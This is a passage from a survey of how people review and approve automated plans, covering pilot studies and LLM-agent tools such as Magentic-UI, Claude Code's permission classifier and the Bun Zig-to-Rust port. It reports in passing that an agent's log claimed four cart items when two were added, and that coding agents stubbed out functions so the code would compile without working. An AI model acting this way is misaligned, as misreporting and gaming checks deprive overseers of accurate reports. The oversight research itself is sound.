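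*User Interaction with an Automated Solver* (Cortellessa, Cesta and colleagues, 2004) describes MEXAR, a tool for making these decisions. Like MAPGEN, it was based on constraints. The user chose a method for producing a first solution, could apply another method to improve it, then compared the results and selected one.

The developers expected mission planners to distrust a "black box", so they adopted what they called the glass box principle. MEXAR displayed the observations on a timeline above a graph of the data in each store, with a line marking the store's capacity. The planned transmissions appeared below the graph. If the graph rose above the line, data would be lost unless the probe sent some of it sooner.

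This display probably lets operators check for an overfull store without a decomposition tree, because it plots the quantity that can go wrong and the fault has an obvious shape. An evacuation planner could do something similar for INSPECT by plotting the number of people waiting against the number the team can search before the helicopters leave.

Cortellessa and colleagues included a usability study in the tool's development to find problems in the interaction between user and system. This is a sensible way to improve an interface, but it does not test whether users catch faults.

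### Working faster and liking it

Speed and satisfaction are easier to measure, and a planner can improve both. *RADAR* (Grover, Sengupta and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool designed to help a fire chief plan the response to a burning building. The chief builds the plan, while the program checks it, suggests actions and tracks resources such as ambulances.

The researchers ran their experiments with iPass, a related program that helps graduate students plan their studies. They removed some of its functions for comparison and found that participants planned faster and were more satisfied with checking and suggestions than without support.

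Study plans suit such a program well because universities write down most of the rules. A fire chief may know things the program does not, such as that a gate is locked or a crew is exhausted. Grover and colleagues acknowledge that the person and the planner can have different models of the same problem, and that more automation can make people respond much worse when the automation fails. The time saved on study plans is therefore weak evidence that a fire chief would catch a bad suggestion.

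They also contrast RADAR with MAPGEN, where they consider the planner to be "in the driver's seat". That description is hard to reconcile with the fact that MAPGEN's operators avoided the fully automatic function and added observations a few at a time.

*Mixed-Initiative Goal Manipulation* (Cox and Zhang, 2007) compared two ways of presenting planning to users. One presented it as a search through possible steps. The other let users work with goals, which they could change or assign resources to as the situation developed. Many users did better with goals.

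This is encouraging for hierarchical planning because the upper levels of a tree are often close to goals. An operator might well find it easier to think about gathering people than about individual vehicles. But the users in this experiment were making plans, whereas someone checking a plan may have to look below the goal to find a problem such as a weak bridge.

### Thirty pilots and a bad suggestion

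An experiment on flight planning comes closer to measuring whether people reject a faulty plan. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to change a flight's route because of bad weather. The pilots had an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying experience. The researchers assigned them at random to three versions of a planning program, ten to each:

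- With the sketching version, pilots drew routes themselves, and the program calculated fuel, arrival time and recommended altitudes.
- The constraint version could also propose a route on request, within limits on turbulence and rain that the pilot set.
- The automatic version had both functions and showed a proposed route from the start.

All the pilots worked through the same four cases in the same order. In the third, the automatic version proposed a poor route to the east, between two severe thunderstorms that might have merged. A route further west was better, but the program treated the weather forecast as certain, so it did not account for the risk of flying between the storms.

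The following table gives the number of pilots out of ten in each group for two of the cases:

| | Sketching | Constraint | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: chose the program's route, which was acceptable | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 1: displayed the detailed airways | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| Case 3: chose the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Case 3: worked out routes in more than one direction | 5 | 3 | 9 |

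Four of the ten pilots who saw the bad suggestion from the start accepted it, compared with one of the ten who had to draw their own route. The direction of this difference is worrying, but the groups were small. If the version had made no difference, a split at least this uneven in the five poor choices would still occur about 30% of the time. A study would need about 30 pilots per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 10% and 40%.

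The pilots' reasoning is more informative than the totals. Nine of the ten in the automatic group worked out alternatives in detail, so they were not simply accepting what the program suggested. Several drew the western route, saw moderate turbulence near its end and rejected it for that reason alone. They then went back to the program's route without examining its danger as closely. One of them later said he would have preferred the western route.

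The constraint version could also mislead pilots, because a request that seemed safer could produce a more dangerous plan. If a pilot asked for no turbulence and no rain, the program proposed the eastern route, which was more dangerous than the western route it proposed if the pilot allowed a little of each. This happened because the program had no measure of how uncertain the forecast was.

Layton and colleagues suggest that a program should offer the best route in each direction, so that pilots have to compare the routes. HICAP's list of methods for a task served a similar purpose. But Layton and colleagues also warn that people may fixate on the options offered and overlook a better one, or fail to notice that all of them are poor.

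Removing the suggestions would have caused other problems. In the second case, the better route was to the north, where there were tailwinds. Nine pilots in the constraint group and all ten in the automatic group went north, but four of the sketchers went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. In the third case, one sketcher went all the way round the storms to the east and used 24% more fuel than the western route required.

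Pilots also sometimes chose well without a thorough check. Only three of the ten pilots in the constraint group displayed the winds in the second case, so at least six chose the better direction without looking at them. Some may have reasonably relied on the program's fuel and time estimates, which took wind into account. But an observer who recorded only the final choice could not have distinguished them from any pilots who accepted the route without checking.

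### The level at which people read a plan

The first case suggests how a hierarchy might affect checking. The sketchers had to choose each leg of their route, so they zoomed in on the map. At one point they saw that the shorter leg passed close to the forecast storm, and many chose a wider path in case the forecast was wrong. Most pilots with a proposed route judged it on the national map, where it looked fine. That map showed the route's overall direction, but it was easy to miss how close the route came to the storm.

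Reading only the details can be just as misleading. In the third case, the sketcher who chose the poor eastern route picked it one leg at a time, avoiding the nearest storm each time. He never compared the whole route with one to the west. Afterwards he, too, said the western route was clearly better.

If people read a decomposition tree in the same way, an operator who stays at the top level might approve GATHER, INSPECT and TRANSPORT without noticing the bridge under COLLECT. An operator who goes through every step might check the bridge carefully but never consider whether assembling at the embassy would have been safer. Operators can move between these levels of the tree, but it has nothing to indicate when they should.

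Pilots praised the program enthusiastically. One said that using it was "like delegating responsibility", and another wished that airlines already had something like it. In the same experiment, eight of the 30 pilots chose a dangerous route. The comments are good evidence that pilots would have welcomed the tool, but they do not indicate whether it helped them reject bad plans.

### Approving assignments in a disaster game

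Fischer, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2016), in *In-the-loop or on-the-loop?*, studied approval during an operation. They built a game in which players outdoors rescued targets from an imaginary radioactive cloud while others coordinated them from a headquarters. Each rescue needed two people with the right roles, such as a soldier and a transporter to move fuel.

A planning program chose the pairs and their targets. In one field trial, it sent instructions straight to the players outdoors while headquarters watched and stepped in when necessary. In another, headquarters received the assignments first and could check and edit them before approving.

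The program had prepared for refusals in advance, so it could quickly offer a new plan when somebody refused an assignment. If each of n players may accept or refuse, there are 2ⁿ combinations of responses, or 256 for eight players. Fast replanning matters because an operator may hesitate to reject a plan if the replacement takes ten minutes to arrive.

Fischer and colleagues found that the coordinators and the program worked together successfully in most cases, and that the coordinators inspected and corrected the program's plans. This is evidence that people intervene when they have the chance and the time. The researchers suggest that checking plans before release may be preferable when unexpected problems are likely.

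The study does not establish how many bad assignments the coordinators missed. The researchers analysed video and game records to understand how people worked together, and they changed the system between trials based on what they learned. Each assignment named only two people, a target and a safe place, so a coordinator could check it at a glance, which is hardly possible with a battle plan of 500 actions. The planner was not hierarchical, so the coordinators had no tree to consult.

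### Comparing the tree with the flat plan

None of these studies gave reviewers the same faulty plan with and without its hierarchy and counted the faults they found. Layton and colleagues varied who proposed the route, Cox and Zhang varied how people made a plan, and Grover and colleagues varied the help people received while planning. Combining the results would not isolate the effect of the hierarchy, because the tasks, users and programs all differed.

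The rover mission cannot provide the missing evidence either. Its operators understood their plans partly because they had built them piece by piece, which someone who receives a finished plan has not done. To help such a reviewer, a tree would have to replace some of that experience, and only a test with people who had not made the plan could show whether it does.

Such a test would have to be larger than most of the experiments described so far. Let p₁ be the share of faults that reviewers find in the flat plan and p₂ the share they find with the tree. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of chances to find a fault in each format is roughly:

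n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

If the tree raised the share from 60% to 75%, n would be about 149. That would take fifteen reviewers per format, with ten faults each, if every result were independent. More are needed because careful reviewers tend to find more faults than careless ones, so ten results from one person provide less information than ten results from ten people. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between one reviewer's results, the number needed rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 29 reviewers per format. Having reviewers swap formats for a second plan, as suggested for the army officers, would reduce the number.

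The choice of reviewers and faults would matter as much as their number. Kirkpatrick and colleagues, in the workshop volume edited by Ferguson and colleagues, recommend that evaluations specify a system's intended users and tasks so that readers can judge how far the results apply. A tree that helps fire directors find a missing task might not help pilots judge a storm. The researchers should therefore report each type of fault separately.

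## Plan approval for language-model agents

A language-model agent usually writes its plan in ordinary language, without a task library. It may show the plan to the user before carrying it out by running commands, editing files or operating a web browser. The user then has much the same job as an officer reading one of CADET's battle plans. However, many of the checks for hierarchical plans depend on methods, preconditions and a decomposition tree, which the agent's plan may not have.

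### Plans, edits and permissions

Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, asks for the user's approval before and during the work. Its plans are lists of steps, each with a title, details and the name of the agent that will do it (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, 2025). In the two-step plan for making a spreadsheet of recent research papers, a browsing agent finds the papers and then a coding agent creates the file. The user can edit the steps, ask for a new plan or press a button to accept. A lead agent then decides when each step is complete. If it concludes that the plan needs changing, it writes a new one and asks the user to approve it.

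Accepting a plan in Magentic-UI releases all its steps at once, whereas O-Plan's authority scheme would have let the user release them phase by phase. But Magentic-UI also requests permission for some individual actions. It scrolls without asking, because its developers classed scrolling as never irreversible, and requests permission for every file upload, which they classed as always irreversible. They classed clicking a button as possibly irreversible, so the program uses a language model to determine which clicks need permission.

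Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, also presents plans for approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a default of asking the user before running commands or changing files. In August 2026 the company changed that default for most individual and team subscriptions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an automatic classifier now reviews each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program resumes asking the user. For users who keep the new default, the plan may be the main thing they approve before seeing the finished work.

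### What approval covers

Suppose the operator in the invented evacuation has a language-model agent that can message teams and book helicopters. The agent proposes this plan:

1. Bring the evacuees together safely.
2. Carry out appropriate security checks.
3. Fly everyone to safety.

These steps look like GATHER, INSPECT and TRANSPORT, but in the task library INSPECT means searching the evacuees for weapons. "Appropriate security checks" could mean a search, a comparison of names with a passenger list, or a message asking the embassy whether it has any concerns. An operator who expects a search might therefore approve a plan in which the agent only sends the message.

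Let r(s) be the number of different ways in which an agent might reasonably carry out step s. If the choices are independent, approving the steps s₁, …, sₙ covers this many courses of action:

r(s₁) × r(s₂) × … × r(sₙ)

If there are two ways to bring people together, three kinds of security check and two ways to fly people out, an operator who approves the plan has approved 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 courses of action. An unfinished HTN plan also leaves choices open, but the operator can look them up in the library, which has exactly two methods for GATHER, for example. Nobody has a complete list of what "appropriate security checks" might mean in the agent's plan, and the agent may also do something that no reasonable reader would count as a security check.

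The difference is partly one of degree. Even an approved tree specifies the steps only down to the primitive tasks, so a team told to INSPECT might search bags but not coats. But the people who wrote the library can define those tasks in advance, without time pressure, and the definitions stay the same from one plan to the next.

The properties of an HTN plan carry over to different extents:

| Property of an HTN plan | In a language model's plan | Check that remains |
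|---|---|---|
| Every decomposition follows a method in the library | The agent writes new steps for each request | Compare the steps with an independent checklist |
| A program can quickly verify the plan if it has the tree | There are no methods to compare with | None, unless somebody translates the steps into library tasks |
| Steps have stated conditions and effects | The text leaves most of them unstated | Simulate the tools whose effects somebody has described |
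| Causal links record which steps depend on others | An explanation is more newly written text | Work out the dependencies separately |
| The approved primitive steps are the ones to carry out | The agent interprets the steps and may depart from them | Compare its actions with the plan, then check the result |

The operator can still guard against a missed search. A checklist drawn from doctrine includes a search for weapons, so the operator notices that step 2 is vague and changes it to "Have the screening team search every evacuee for weapons before boarding." The new wording is less ambiguous, but the agent may not follow it. The operator therefore also requires the agent to ask permission before it tells the helicopters to leave. When it asks, the operator compares the number of people searched with the number boarding. If the screening team has searched 58 of 61 passengers, the operator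 can hold the flight or accept the risk.

The count should come from the screening team, because an agent's own report may be wrong. *HierarchiCraft* (Zhou, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent whose log listed four items as added to a shopping cart when only two were there. One participant in the study expected to believe such a report and discover the error only when the groceries arrived.

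The last two checks also work for an HTN plan, because they concern what happens rather than how the plan was made. Only these two checks in the example could reveal that the team had too few people to search everyone in time.

Operators lose the conformity check when a language model writes the plan, but the model can propose an evacuation from several sites, as Operation Sharp Edge required, even if nobody has written a method for one. Its plan might also account for a weak bridge mentioned in the briefing.

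### Editing a plan and following its execution

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested how people use both kinds of control. They recruited 347 people online and analysed the results of 248, excluding the rest for reasons such as failing an attention check. Each participant worked with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, setting alarms and booking flights. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already an old model at the time. Each plan was a numbered outline with up to three levels, and three of the six original plans had faults.

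The researchers divided the participants into four groups. Some could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action during execution, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. These are the shares of correct results for three of the tasks and for all six together:

| Task | Neither | Editing only | Execution only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy euros and sell dollars (faulty plan) | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
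| Set and change alarms (correct plan) | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Plan a trip to Japan (correct plan) | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average of all six | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

In the currency task, one step of the plan contained two transactions, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it left out the other. Participants had learned this rule in a tutorial and had a button for splitting steps, yet few fixed the problem. In the alarm task, the plan needed no editing, and letting people edit it made the results significantly worse. The differences between the overall averages were not significant.

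Participants also said whether they trusted each plan to lead to a correct result. Two groups could not edit the plans and saw them as the agent had written them. Averaged over the tasks, about 87% of these participants trusted the faulty plans, and about the same share trusted the correct ones. Some of that trust was reasonable, because the agent often completed one task correctly despite a flaw in its plan. But the currency plan never worked without editing, and 80% to 89% of these participants trusted it.

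These figures come close to the measure missing from the Army experiments. At Fort Leavenworth, a low edit rate could mean that the plan was good or that the officers had missed its faults. Because He and colleagues knew which plans were faulty, they could tell the two apart. They also measured unnecessary changes. On the three tasks with perfect plans, average quality fell from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8 when participants could edit. Most of those who could edit did so, and they deleted steps 394 times, more than twice as often as they added steps.

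The trip to Japan shows why approving a plan isn't enough. The plan was correct, but during execution the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Participants who could correct its actions did much better than those who could only edit the plan, though even they failed more than three-quarters of the time. Across all tasks, He and colleagues examined 717 cases in which the plan was perfect, and the result was still wrong in 235 of them, about a third. Nearly half of those failures involved a wrong detail, such as an incorrect value for an action, and nearly half involved an action the agent could not validly specify.

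Current models would probably make far fewer of these mistakes, so the one-third figure is a poor guide to agents in 2026. The finding about people may last longer, since a newer model's faulty plan is likely to look at least as convincing. But the experiment doesn't show whether hierarchy helps, because every group saw the same kind of outline, with no flat version for comparison.

Mozannar and colleagues used simulated users to estimate how much human help improves Magentic-UI's results. On 162 questions that required web browsing, reading files and similar work, the agent alone succeeded 30.3% of the time. When a language model played a user with extra information about each task, success rose to 51.9%. This is weak evidence for plan review because the simulated user could not only comment on the plan but also help during the work and supply the final answer when the agent had none. The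 simulated user supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, which alone could account for most of the gain.

They also watched 12 people use the program for an hour. Participants often edited plans, usually to add personal preferences. Several found that the agent followed the plan faithfully, but three said it had not applied their changes. One participant noticed that the agent was looking for aquarium prices somewhere other than the official website, but said, "I'm just gonna trust it." An experiment that counts only corrections would miss cases like this and so underestimate how many faults reviewers notice.

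### What happens after many approvals

As users of Claude Code gain experience, they tend to give it more control but also interrupt it more often. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run with fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%, according to Blockchain News. Over the same range, interruptions rose from about 5% of turns to 9%, where a turn is one stretch of the agent's work.

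Experienced users therefore seem to supervise agents as they work instead of approving each action in advance. Some of the increase in interruptions may result directly from this change, since users who no longer receive permission prompts have to interrupt to stop actions they would previously have refused. The Greek Courier's reprint of the study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), also notes that manual approval was the default, so some users may simply have been changing the settings to suit their preferences.

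The most experienced users may also be unrepresentative. The approval data cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study in February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions in those five months averaged about five a day. People who disliked working this way may have stopped long before reaching 750.

The officers who tested CADET also stopped stepping through its plans once they trusted it. Neither change shows whether people missed more faults. Anthropic later measured this directly for single commands. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and told them it was evaluating them, but not on what. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did no harm if approved.

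The testers refused only 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that the testers missed, but failed to block six that they refused.

The experiment is strong evidence that people approve dangerous commands when prompts are frequent and mostly harmless. The rate may differ for developers working on their own projects, who have more to lose and know the code better. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its agent can work with fewer interruptions. But unlike in most studies of plan review, the researchers knew exactly which approvals were mistakes.

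In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. This may be because plans appear less often than permission prompts and come before the agent has done much work. The higher rejection rate is encouraging, but a rejection doesn't show that the user found a fault. Magentic-UI's users often changed plans to suit their preferences, and Claude Code's users may reject plans for the same reason. Anthropic gives no figure for how often people reject a plan with a known fault.

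The classifier blocks dangerous commands, so it can't catch a missing step. If an agent's evacuation plan leaves out the search, every message and booking may be harmless in itself, so somebody still has to notice the omission.

### Agents with an explicit hierarchy

Several research groups have tried to reintroduce task hierarchies in agents. Zhou and colleagues first watched ten people try three existing agents on tasks such as shopping and booking travel. In one hotel search, a user wanted 4 to 12 July, but the agent chose 9 to 12 July and then, after a correction, 4 July to 12 August. Participants could not tell whether a correction would last. They also found long lists of steps disorienting and wanted to open only the part of a plan where they suspected an error.

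The HierarchiCraft system starts with an outline from a language model and turns it into HTN methods with preconditions. The user sees the resulting tree and can approve or pause work at any level. The user can also correct the tree by choosing another decomposition, editing it directly, or describing a new method in ordinary language. HierarchiCraft stores each correction in its task library and can reuse it when the preconditions hold.

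In the evacuation, an operator could write, "If gunmen hold the road, use an escort." The program would turn this into a method for GATHER with gunmen on the road as a precondition. The planner would then be guaranteed to apply the method only when its information about the situation included the gunmen, but the value of that guarantee depends on how the program translates the operator's words. If the program stored the precondition as "there are gunmen in the city", the planner would follow a rule the operator never intended. An operator can find that mistake by reading the stored method, which is much easier than finding a mistake in a correction made somewhere in a long conversation.

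The corrections are also reviewed less thoroughly than an official procedure, so one person's hurried fix can become a method that later users rely on. The paper by Zhou and colleagues mentions a comparative evaluation but gives no results, so it doesn't establish whether the tree helps people find more faults.

Héctor Muñoz-Avila of the HICAP team and two colleagues presented the planner ChatHTN in 2025. It queries ChatGPT for a decomposition only when no method in its library fits a task, and it checks that the proposed steps achieve the task's stated effects. Its developers proved that any plan it returns achieves the tasks it was given, even though ChatGPT's suggestions may be wrong.

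With gunmen on the road and no escort available, the invented library has no way to carry out GATHER. ChatHTN could ask ChatGPT for a decomposition and might receive a plan to collect people by boat. The decomposition passes if its steps bring the evacuees together. But the proof covers only the effects that somebody has written down. If ChatGPT had to decompose EVACUATE, and the only stated effect were that the evacuees are safe, it could leave out INSPECT. The plan would still pass, because TRANSPORT doesn't depend on INSPECT. A reviewer would therefore want the display to mark which branches came from the library and which from the language model.

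Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *R-HTN*, add rules about situations that an agent must avoid. Each rule, called a directive, is a function δ that is true in any state that breaks the rule. Before taking an action a in state s, the agent checks two things:

- whether δ(s) is true, meaning that the current situation already breaks the rule
- whether δ(a(s)) is true, meaning that the situation after the action would break it

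If either is true, one version of the agent stops and waits for a new command, while the other changes its tasks and looks for another way to reach the goal. In the evacuation, a directive could be true whenever a helicopter carries an unsearched passenger. If somebody had deleted INSPECT from the plan, the first agent would stop before boarding, and the second might put the search back. The check works even though the approved plan is faulty, because the directive concerns the situation rather than the plan.

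The researchers tested both versions against an agent that ignored directives. Five simulated aircraft had to reach their destinations on a 20 × 20 grid with ten forbidden zones, some of which moved during the test. The team ran 100 trials for each type of agent at each of 11 rates of movement:

| Agent | Destinations reached, out of 5 | Violations per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores directives | 2 to 3 | 4 to 6 |
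| Stops | 2 to 2.5 | 0 |
| Finds another way | 4 to 4.5 | 0 |

The design largely explains the absence of violations. Forbidden zones never appeared on top of an aircraft, there was always a route between them, and each action had a predictable result. The agents needed to look only one step ahead, but a helicopter that takes off before anyone checks whether it can land may then have no acceptable next step. If two directives conflict, the current program chooses one arbitrarily.

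Within those assumptions, the agent will not take a step that it predicts will break a directive. The task may still fail, and the rule may be unwise in the circumstances. In Mogadishu, for example, refusing to fly unsearched passengers might have put them in greater danger. The features Muñoz-Avila and colleagues want to add include a way for a user to override the agent's refusal, which would be essential for an evacuation.

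### One engineer and a million lines

A much larger project shows how little of an agent's work one person may be able to read. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how the creator of Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, used Claude to move 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Up to 64 instances of Claude worked at once, and the final change added 1,009,272 lines. In the busiest hour, the agents saved 695 sets of changes, about one every five seconds.

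At an assumed 500 lines an hour, reading every new line would have taken Sumner about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work. Sumner instead checked at several levels:

- Before the work started, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, then read the resulting guide.
- The agents translated three files as a trial before starting on all 1,448.
- At least two further instances of Claude looked for faults in each change. Sumner checked whether they were catching real differences and following the guide.
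- Sumner monitored the agents' output and read many passages of old and new code side by side.
- Before accepting the result, Sumner confirmed that the full test suite was running and that it passed on every platform.

The translation guide served partly as a task library. By reading one rule, a person could check an approach that the agents would use hundreds of times. But an HTN planner can apply a method only as written, whereas these agents could interpret their instructions. When Sumner told them to get every part of the program to compile, they began replacing troublesome functions with empty ones, so the code would have compiled without working properly. Sumner changed the reviewing agents' instructions, and the replacements stopped within a few hours.

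Reading samples is a good way to find such repeated mistakes and a poor way to find isolated ones. Suppose that 14 of the 1,448 files contain the same kind of fault, and that a reader always recognises it. The chance of finding at least one example depends on how many randomly chosen files the person reads:

| Files read | Fault in 14 files | Fault in one file |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | About 39% | About 3% |
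| 300 | About 96% | About 21% |

Even careful comparison can miss a fault when the old and new code look alike. In one program translated from Zig to Rust, a line containing a check closely matched the original but behaved differently. The Zig check runs in every version of the program, while the Rust check is removed, along with any code inside it, from the version that users receive. This check contained a necessary step, so a feature that updates web pages during editing broke for some users, even though the developers' test version worked.

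Sumner reports 19 known regressions (things that worked before the change and broke afterwards), which is few for a project of this size, and all have since been fixed. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, but some outside evidence suggests that the new code went into real use. Willison (2026) found the version number of a not-yet-released Bun inside an installed copy of Claude Code.

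The port was unusually easy to check because the old program showed what the new one should do, and Bun already had about 60,000 tests that worked with either language. Sumner could run them all before anyone relied on the result. An operator approving an evacuation has no old version to compare the plan with, and can test it beforehand only in a simulation or a rehearsal.
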